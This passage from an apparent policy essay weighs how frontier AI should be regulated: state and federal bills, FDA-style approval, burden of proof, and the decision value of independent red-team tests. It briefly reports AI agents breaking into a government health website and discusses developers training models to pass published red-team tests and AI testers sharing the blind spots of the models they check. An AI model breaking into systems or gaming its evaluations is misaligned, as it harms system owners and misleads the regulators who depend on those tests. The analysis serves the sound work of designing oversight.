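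The former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler objects to the voluntary phase. He points out that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel banking committee, worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. Hassabis also does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, makes the more basic objection that the thresholds and assessor institutions the plan relies on mostly do not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of what is missing. OpenAI has at least backed two California bills that would help, SB 813 on designating independent assessors and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. It also wants a duty to promptly notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks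 into during testing. The state laws' definitions of a critical incident mostly require death, injury or very large losses, so they might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

The Great American AI Act has the heaviest fines. ArcaMax reports liability of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. But the draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but considers it harmful on balance because of that clause. Anthropic would accept Congress overriding state laws only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a separate bill in September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). As of Tam's November overview, none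 of the proposals in Congress had become law.

Australia's plan came after OpenAI agents broke into a government health website. Companies would have to "allow" independent evaluation. Depending on the final wording, this could mean that they must obtain an evaluation or only that they must let evaluators in. In the latter case, a company would comply even if nobody asked to test its model. The government has not published a draft law, a definition of a frontier company or a start date. It has agreed to explore limits on how officials may use a company's own incident reports against it. Such limits would make companies more willing to report, but overly generous ones could let a company escape punishment by confessing first.

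### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, defends the agency's controlled-trial rule, but in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) he and Carson Ezell say they think a simple version of approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly. They define approval regulation as a system in which the government licenses a product partly or wholly on the basis of compulsory experiments.

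Unlike a drug, which is a fixed substance that a company proposes for a stated disease, a frontier model has many uses, and its developer or customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools after approval. This makes it hard to define what the regulator has approved. Several companies may share responsibility for the result. A model's harms are also less well understood than a drug's side effects, and they can affect people who never used it.

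Clinical trials are a poor model for assessing the risk of AI misuse. In a drug trial, the people at risk are the people taking the drug, so researchers can count injuries among them, but misuse of an AI model can harm people who never use it. Suppose that one AI user in ten million would try to build a biological weapon. A model with 100 million users would have about ten such users, but a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including even one. Researchers would learn almost nothing about misuse from that trial, even if they ran it perfectly. Red teams therefore have to stand in for the attackers, and experts disagree about how well they do so.

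An AI regulator could largely avoid having to assess every use of a model. It could limit its review to a few dangers, as Anthropic proposes with its four risk areas, or approve a model only for the setting in its safety case. The FDA similarly approves a drug for particular uses, though doctors may then prescribe it for others.

Regulators also have experience with products that change after approval. In 2022, Congress confirmed that makers of medical devices, including those that run on AI, could get approval for a plan of future changes. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and needs no new application while it keeps to the plan. A similar plan would work for routine updates to a model's filters, but less well for a new training run, because developers often cannot predict what abilities the run will produce.

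The objection that AI has no agreed trial design is harder to answer. Supporters of approval can argue that regulation helps create the standard it needs, since the FDA published its detailed criteria for controlled studies only in 1970, eight years after Congress required such studies. But Congress had a working method to build on, since British researchers had published a well-known randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948. AI testers have useful methods, but none is as widely accepted. A law passed now should probably require competent outside testing and leave the test design to guidance that officials can revise.

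Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval later. They expect governments to learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better testing methods, which could make some of these problems manageable. The state laws could help governments learn if officials study the reports they receive.

The FDA judges whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, so it can accept serious side effects in a drug that saves lives. The proposals for AI would have regulators assess only danger. An agency that never has to consider a model's benefits will find it easier to refuse approval, and companies that want a balanced decision may eventually have to submit evidence of benefit too.

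### How much proof legislators need

A developer may have to prove that its system is safe before release. Legislators face the separate question of how much proof of danger they need before passing a law. People often conflate the two under the label "evidence-based policy".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, accepts that evidence is valuable but argues that governments neglect some risks when they demand too much of it before regulating. Companies control much of the information and disclose it selectively, and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper therefore recommends that the first rules be designed to produce evidence. Its 15 goals for such rules include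 model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

The argument is persuasive for cheap rules. Suppose a reporting duty costs the industry $20 million a year and would cut the yearly chance $p$ of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth. It is worth having if

$$p > \frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.1 \times \$100\text{ billion}} = 0.2\%$$

A complete halt to development that cost $50 billion a year and removed the danger entirely would be worth its cost only if $p$ exceeded 50 per cent. The figures are invented, but legislators clearly need much less proof for the reporting duty than for a halt. Casper and colleagues' argument does not justify refusing every model that lacks a given study, since refusals can cost far more than reports.

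Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. A year later, he signed SB 53, which the legislature justified by writing that "there is concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from 2026. No American developer will have to undergo a comparable audit until the Illinois requirement starts in 2028. If the audits are useful, waiting for better evidence delayed their benefits by two years.

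A legislator can accept a low burden of proof for passing a law and still place only a light one on developers, which is roughly what the three states did. It is also consistent to want strong proof of danger before creating an approval agency and then want that agency to be strict.

### Whether required tests favour large firms

A test costs a small developer about as much as a large one. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05 per cent of a company's revenue at $10 billion in annual sales, 1 per cent at $500 million and 50 per cent at $10 million. This is why the e-cigarette rules burdened small shops most. Large AI companies might therefore welcome strict rules that keep competitors out, and it is reasonable to be suspicious when they ask for such rules.

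Nearly all the schemes exempt small firms. The main duties and main civil penalties in the state laws apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and Lehane wants federal rules for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". Under such rules, the largest companies would pay for tests that their small competitors would not have to run.

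The exemptions create a different problem, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Newsom gave this as another reason for his veto, warning that focusing on the largest models could create a false sense of security. The legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need new laws. That could happen soon, because Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs $10^{26}$ calculations today would need only $10^{25}$ in a little over two years, below the state threshold.

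A revenue threshold also misses a company that has raised billions from investors but has not yet sold anything. Anthropic's framework would cover such a company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic also suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. That would target the danger more directly, but someone would have to test a small company's model to find out whether the company was exempt. Public funding for a short first test would keep the testing from burdening small companies. Anthropic already proposes government or pooled funding for evaluators, though mainly to protect their independence.

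Exemptions do not stop large firms from influencing the tests. The leading laboratories would fund Hassabis's standards body and have representatives on its board, though independent experts would hold a majority. The laboratories could favour tests that suit their own methods, such as tests that assume the developer keeps its model on its own servers. A growing competitor with an openly available model would have to meet those tests once it lost its exemption. Lehane warns against rules that entrench incumbents, though his own company, OpenAI, is an incumbent. Public funding and an open consultation on each test would protect against this influence better than the companies' assurances.

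## When a missing study should decide the outcome

A study matters to a decision only if one of its possible results would change that decision. A regulator can use simple decision theory to test whether a missing study meets this condition. The example below applies the test to the imaginary AI assistant, whose developer never hired an independent red team. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the method.

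### When a test result can change the decision

Let $p$ be the probability, given everything in the file, that the assistant is unsafe. Approving a safe assistant brings a benefit $B$, approving an unsafe one causes a loss $L$, and refusing brings neither. Approval is worthwhile on average when

$$(1-p)B - pL > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the loss is 19 times the benefit, the limit is $1/20$, or 5 per cent.

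Suppose reviewers put $p$ at 10 per cent, so that without further evidence they should refuse. Suppose also that a red-team test flags 80 per cent of unsafe assistants and 10 per cent of safe ones. Of 1,000 assistants like this one, 100 would be unsafe, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 90 of the 900 safe ones. Therefore

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{fail}) = \frac{80}{80+90} \approx 47\% \qquad P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{20}{20+810} \approx 2.4\%$$

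The regulator should approve after a pass and refuse after a fail, so the test decides the outcome.

It would not do so from every starting point. The range is easiest to find with odds, $p/(1-p)$. A fail multiplies the odds that the assistant is unsafe by $0.8/0.1 = 8$, and a pass multiplies them by $0.2/0.9 = 2/9$. The 5 per cent limit corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. The result can change the decision only if a fail would push the odds above that limit and a pass would bring them below it:

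$$8\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{19} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2}{9}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{1}{19} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{153} < p < \frac{9}{47}$$

The range is about 0.65 to 19 per cent. The regulator should approve below that range even after a failed test, and refuse above it even after a pass. An assistant that only forty vetted vaccine laboratories can use might well start below 0.65 per cent, in which case there is no benefit in insisting on the test.

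Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, advised them to order a test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one they should withhold treatment, and above the upper one they should treat without testing. Pauker and Kassirer also count the risks of the test itself. For a regulator, the equivalent is mostly the money and time that testing takes. At a starting $p$ of 10 per cent, approving only after a pass is worth

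$$0.81B - 0.02 \times 19B = 0.43B$$

so the regulator should demand the test if it costs less than that. This particular test is never worth more than about two-thirds of $B$, whatever the starting point. A study that would delay a product until most of its benefit had gone is therefore not worth waiting for, however informative it is.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Limit on $p$ | Range in which the result can change the decision | What to do at $p$ = 10% |
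|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.65% to 19% | Refuse unless the assistant passes |
| Loss of $99B$ instead of $19B$ | 1% | 0.13% to 4.3% | Refuse even after a pass |
| Loss of $4B$, as in a small release that the developer can halt | 20% | 3.0% to 53% | Approve unless the assistant fails |
| Test flags only 30% of unsafe assistants | 5% | 1.7% to 6.3% | Refuse even after a pass |

The second row shows that a missing test matters less when the possible loss is very large, because one pass is too weak to justify approval. Two passes would bring $p$ down to about 0.5 per cent and satisfy the stricter limit, provided that the two red teams didn't share a blind spot. The third row supports staged release, because the regulator can let a small trial begin while the test is still under way. The last row shows why a rule has to specify the quality of a study.

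In practice, reviewers have no reliable value for $p$. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that guidance on how to use the results of risk analyses in safety cases is still underdeveloped. But reviewers only need to know whether $p$ lies inside the range, which is wide. Suppose one reviewer estimates $p$ at 2 per cent and another at 15 per cent. Without the test, they disagree about whether to approve. After a pass, their estimates are about 0.5 and 3.8 per cent, and after a fail, about 14 and 59 per cent, so they agree on the decision in either case. A good test is therefore especially useful when experts' starting estimates differ a lot, as they do for frontier AI.

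The starting estimate also determines how heavy the burden of proof is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes safety cases as a way to put that burden on the developer. If reviewers take this to mean a starting $p$ of 30 per cent, a pass lowers it only to 8.7 per cent and the decision still goes against the developer. A regulator can choose to be that cautious, but it should then say what evidence would be enough.

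The model leaves out most of what a regulator can do besides approve or refuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that if tests do not show an AI model to be acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, more mitigations or further training. More tests improve the estimate of the risk, while mitigations and retraining can lower the risk itself. A developer that is missing a test may therefore be able to get under the limit through mitigations or retraining instead, as long as someone can tell how well its mitigations work.

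### What a missing result suggests

So far the calculation has treated a missing test as no information at all. That is right only if the developer never ran it. Suppose half of developers run the test privately and submit the result only if they pass. An unsafe assistant then arrives without a result if its developer did not test, or tested and failed:

$$P(\text{missing}\mid\text{unsafe}) = 0.5 + 0.5\times0.8 = 0.9$$

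$$P(\text{missing}\mid\text{safe}) = 0.5 + 0.5\times0.1 = 0.55$$

The missing result multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.55$, or about 1.6, and raises $p$ from 10 to about 15 per cent. If a tenth of developers tested privately, it would raise $p$ to 10.7 per cent. If all of them did, it would raise $p$ to 47 per cent, the same as a fail would.

Two economists worked out the extreme case. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie but may say as little as he likes. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said so. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So every seller whose box isn't empty discloses how many apples it holds. Milgrom (1981), in *Good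 News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result and gives a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. If disclosure costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator adopts "extreme skepticism", and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

If this held in practice, a required-evidence rule would be unnecessary. The regulator could weigh the file as a whole and assume the worst about any gap, and companies would fill the gaps themselves. But Grossman assumes that the seller already knows how many apples are in the box. A developer that has not run a red-team test does not know how it would turn out, and the regulator cannot tell that developer from one that is hiding a failure.

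Developers can exploit that doubt. Take assistants with an initial 3 per cent chance of being unsafe, which the regulator would approve without a test. If half of their developers test privately and hide the failures, a missing result raises $p$ to 4.8 per cent. This is still just under the limit, so the regulator is right, given what it knows, to approve every assistant with a missing result. But about one in nine of those assistants failed a hidden test, and the ones that failed have a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe.

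People also tend to be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which some participants could disclose or withhold information and others had to guess it. Those with bad news mostly withheld it, and many of the guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A professional reviewer should do better than a laboratory volunteer, but a regulator of frontier models will get little feedback, because it will see few applications and may not learn for years whether it guessed right.

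One remedy is to make developers register every test before it starts and report every result. This stops them from hiding failures, but it can also stop them from testing. A developer whose assistant starts at 3 per cent would be approved without the test. Running the test brings a 12 per cent chance of a failure that the developer must report, so it does better not to run it, even though the test would be worth about $0.36B$ to everyone else. A duty to disclose therefore works properly only together with a duty to test. This seems a better argument for naming a study in advance than the usual one about dishonest companies, because it applies equally to a company that would never hide a result.

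### Safeguards that fail together

A developer with a missing test will usually point to its other protections. The imaginary developer has four: refusal training, output filters, user vetting and monitoring. Suppose each fails 10 per cent of the time against a capable attacker, and call the assistant unsafe if all four fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is

$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

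or 1 in 10,000. This is far below the 0.65 per cent at which the red-team test starts to matter, so the developer could reasonably say that the missing test makes no difference.

Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of some shared cause that defeats all four at once. Each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, which means about 8.2 per cent of the time when the shared cause is absent. The probability that all four fail becomes

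$$0.02 + 0.98\times0.082^4 \approx 0.02$$

or 200 times the earlier figure. At 2 per cent the test matters again, because a fail would raise $p$ to 14 per cent, well over the limit. Tests of each safeguard on its own would not reveal the difference, since each fails equally often in both calculations. Somebody has to attack the whole system.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven general ways such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of these failures are shared. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives a reason to look for shared causes of failure but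 doesn't estimate how common they are.

Older industries still face this problem. Britain first formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and nuclear engineers are still refining their estimates of how often components fail from a common cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants treat such failures as important contributors to risk. AI developers have much less operating experience from which to estimate the rate of common-cause failures.

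The problem may also grow as developers use AI for testing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test, and warns that a flaw in the models' shared blind spot would get past all three stages. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. An AI red team built on the same model as the assistant might therefore be a poor substitute for an independent one, even if it made millions of attempts.

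In the imaginary case, a blandly worded request might get past both the refusal training and the filters, since both react to wording, but it would not help anyone pass an identity check. The vetting therefore deserves more credit than a second filter would, even if that filter failed less often. If the 2 per cent risk comes from a shared cause, adding a fifth safeguard with the same weakness leaves the risk at about 2 per cent. Adding one that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, cuts it to about 1 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends several "independent and overlapping" layers of defence, and a developer that wants credit for its layers should have to give evidence that they are independent.

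### The cost of writing rules and of judging cases

A regulator that expects many applications also has to consider how much it will cost to decide them. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content an official or judge supplies later. For example, "test the safeguards adequately" is a standard, and "have an independent red team attack the safeguards for 20 working days" is a rule. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more to use because each company has to work out what they require and each reviewer has to decide whether the company met them.

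It follows that rules become cheaper as cases multiply. Suppose a detailed red-team rule costs $10 million to write and $0.2 million to apply to each case, while a general standard costs $1 million to write and $2 million for each case. The total costs are equal when

$$10 + 0.2n = 1 + 2n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 5$$

where $n$ is the number of applications before the rule goes out of date. A toxicity test that stays valid for decades and applies to tens of thousands of chemicals easily passes that mark. If officials have to rewrite an AI test every year, they need more than five applications a year to recover the cost, and if it goes stale in three months they need more than twenty. There are perhaps ten companies with the most advanced models. A rule could still be the cheaper choice, but only for tests that last.

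Kaplow also points out that how detailed a law is and when it gets its content are separate matters. This helps explain what went wrong with e-cigarettes. Reviewers could apply the FDA's 2021 requirement by ticking a box, as with a simple rule, but the FDA settled it after the companies had filed, so it worked like a standard. The requirement saved reviewers time, but the companies lost the main advantage of knowing a rule beforehand, which is the chance to change what they do.

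Any rule also covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should. Standards can avoid both mistakes, but they give companies more opportunity to influence the decision. For example, only the company knows how burdensome a test would be, so it can exaggerate the burden when it asks a reviewer for an exception.

### Pressure on reviewers and training to the test

The calculations so far assume that officials report their honest estimate of $p$. Under holistic weighing, a minister or company that wants an approval only has to get reviewers to write 4 per cent instead of 10, and no outsider can prove that 4 is wrong. With the numbers above, each approval obtained this way loses $1.0B$ on average, whereas testing first would have gained $0.43B$ before subtracting the cost of the testing.

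Requiring a study makes it harder to pressure a regulator into approving a product, because the study either exists or doesn't. It can still happen, as the approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab showed, but that departure from the usual evidence was visible, and doctors and insurers could judge it for themselves. Any pressure to authorise Glas's fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes would be much harder to detect, because the FDA could have defended its reasoning about the age lock with or without pressure.

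Once a regulator names a test, companies prepare for it. Suppose developers train their assistants on the published red-team methods until the test flags only 30 per cent of unsafe assistants. An assistant that had a 10 per cent probability of being unsafe before the test still has an 8 per cent probability after passing. The regulator, still relying on the old figures, puts the probability at 2.4 per cent and approves the assistant. On average, each such approval loses about $0.6B$. Without any test, the regulator would have refused approval and lost nothing, so a test that has become less accurate in this way is worse than no test if officials go on trusting it.

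The regulator might not notice for a long time that the test had stopped working. Among ten approved assistants, it would expect 0.24 unsafe ones if the test still worked and 0.8 if it didn't, and ten releases are too few to tell the difference. A safer rule would make the test hard to prepare for. It can fix the testers' competence, time, access and pay but let them choose the attacks. Results would be somewhat less consistent, since two red teams will try different things, but results from a fixed list of requests would soon mean very little.

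### The eight groups of cases compared

| Case | What the applicant had to provide | Were substitutes allowed? | Did reviewers read the mitigations? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarettes | A study of switching, by flavour and over time | On paper from August 2021, rarely in practice | Not in 2021; yes in later decisions | Late notice, and illegal products whose makers never applied |
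| New medicines | Controlled trials, once two and now usually one | For features of a trial, but not for having one | Yes, but they can't replace proof that a drug works | Approvals based on weak surrogate measures |
| Chemicals and GM crops | Tests set by tonnage; a feeding study for GM crops | Widely for chemicals, hardly at all for the feeding study | Yes, if the agency checked the file | Weak excuses that nobody read before sale |
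| Offshore and military safety cases | A complete argument, plus a few fixed rules offshore | Yes, except under the fixed rules | Yes, they are the core of the case | Known hazards left open on the Nimrod |
| Automated vehicles | A safety case, an audit, three kinds of test and monitoring | Within each element, but not for a whole element | Yes | Regulators who depended on a company's account of a crash |
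| EU rules for AI models | Adversarial testing; an outside evaluation for signatories of the Code | Yes, after a failed search or for a similar model | The developer does; officials may do so later | Review that can come after release |
| AI developers' own safety cases | Whatever the company's policy says | The company decides | Yes, mostly by its own staff | Safeguards with a common weakness, and no outsider able to refuse |
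| US state laws and AI proposals | Published frameworks and reports; outside tests in most proposals | State reports may say that no outsider tested the model | Published, but no official has to approve them | Small fines and no power to stop a release |

The strictness of the evidence rule explains less of the last column than one might expect. Requiring more studies would not have kept illegal mango-flavored disposable e-cigarettes off the market, made anyone read a chemical company's excuse for a missing study before the product went on sale, or given California the power to stop a release. In at least half of the rows, the main failure lay in who had to apply, who read the file or who could say no. The eight groups were chosen for variety, so they can't support statistics, and most had more than one failure. Still, a legislator with limited time should probably settle those three matters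 before debating which studies to require.

### Which method suits which conditions

The choice between a strict rule and a presumptive requirement depends on how many applicants have a good reason to leave the study out, and on how well reviewers can recognise one. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants do not need the red-team test, because their $p$ is only 0.5 per cent, and the other 70 per cent start at 10 per cent. The test costs each of them $0.2B$ in money and delay. Under a strict rule, everyone takes it. Under a presumptive requirement, everyone asks to be excused, and reviewers approve all the deserving applicants without a test but also wrongly approve a share $e$ of the others. Each mistake costs $1.23B$: the $1.0B$ lost by approving untested, plus the $0.23B$ that testing would have gained after its cost. Allowing exceptions is better if

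$$0.3\times0.2B > 0.7\times e\times1.23B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e < 7\%$$

Reviewers would have to catch more than 93 per cent of bad excuses, which would be hard. But if the deserving applicants cannot run the test, each of them loses the whole value of approval under a strict rule, about $0.9B$. Exceptions are then worthwhile if $e$ is below about 31 per cent. An applicant who finds a study inconvenient therefore has a much weaker claim to an exception than one who cannot carry it out, such as a company with too few patients for a trial.

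A strict rule is therefore suitable when the study could change the decision for almost every applicant, nothing else in a normal file is nearly as informative, and the study is quick and hard to prepare for. Having many similar applications also helps. Controlled trials of drugs for common diseases meet most of these conditions, though they are not quick. A strict rule would not be suitable for requiring automated cars to first drive 275 million miles without a death, because that would take far too long.

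E-cigarettes are an awkward case for this account. A strict rule looks right for them because there were many similar products, a flavour's effect on smokers was hard to predict, and hardly any other evidence could measure it. But that rule would have kept out Glas, even though switching is no longer the deciding question if its age lock works. A strict rule therefore needs one exception, for an applicant whose mitigation removes the problem the study was meant to address, and the regulator has to read the mitigations to apply it. The applicant should have to prove, with evidence as good as the missing study would have provided, that the mitigation works. By that standard, the FDA was probably too generous to Glas.

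A presumptive requirement is suitable only when the study has real substitutes and many applicants have grounds to use them. The European chemicals law, with its cell tests and its exception for low exposure, meets these conditions better than any other case here, yet it let thousands of gaps through. In the formula above, a completeness check that accepts any justification has an $e$ of 100 per cent until someone reads the file. A regulator without the staff to read justifications before approval would do better with a short list of strict requirements than with a long list of waivable tests. It could still accept substitutes that need no judgement, such as a cell test it has already validated.

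Holistic weighing suits fields where applications differ so much that nobody can say in advance which study will matter. A fixed list would often require the wrong study, and there are usually too few similar cases to justify the effort of writing one. The reviewers must be expert enough to ask for what is missing and free to refuse approval. Offshore installations largely meet these conditions.

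The Nimrod fits this pattern only in part. Its age and complicated history seem to suit a free-form argument, but no outside regulator had to accept its safety case, and compulsory leak and failure records might have exposed the fire hazard even to reviewers with little expertise. Such records cost little compared with a new study, and the less a piece of evidence costs, the smaller the chance of changing the decision that justifies demanding it. For a test as accurate as the red-team test, a cost of $0.3B$ would narrow the useful range from 0.65–19 per cent to 2.6–13 per cent, while a cost close to zero would leave it almost unchanged. Regulators can therefore make operating records, test logs and incident reports compulsory even where reviewers weigh everything else as a whole.

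Low cost alone is not enough reason to require a study such as the GM feeding study. Suppose the study detects a harmful plant 64 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm for half of all harmless ones. With the same 5 per cent limit, it could change the decision only if $p$ was between about 3.9 and 6.8 per cent beforehand. For most GM crops that have passed the earlier comparison with a conventional plant, $p$ is presumably well below that range, so the regulator should ignore the study's result whether or not it indicates harm.
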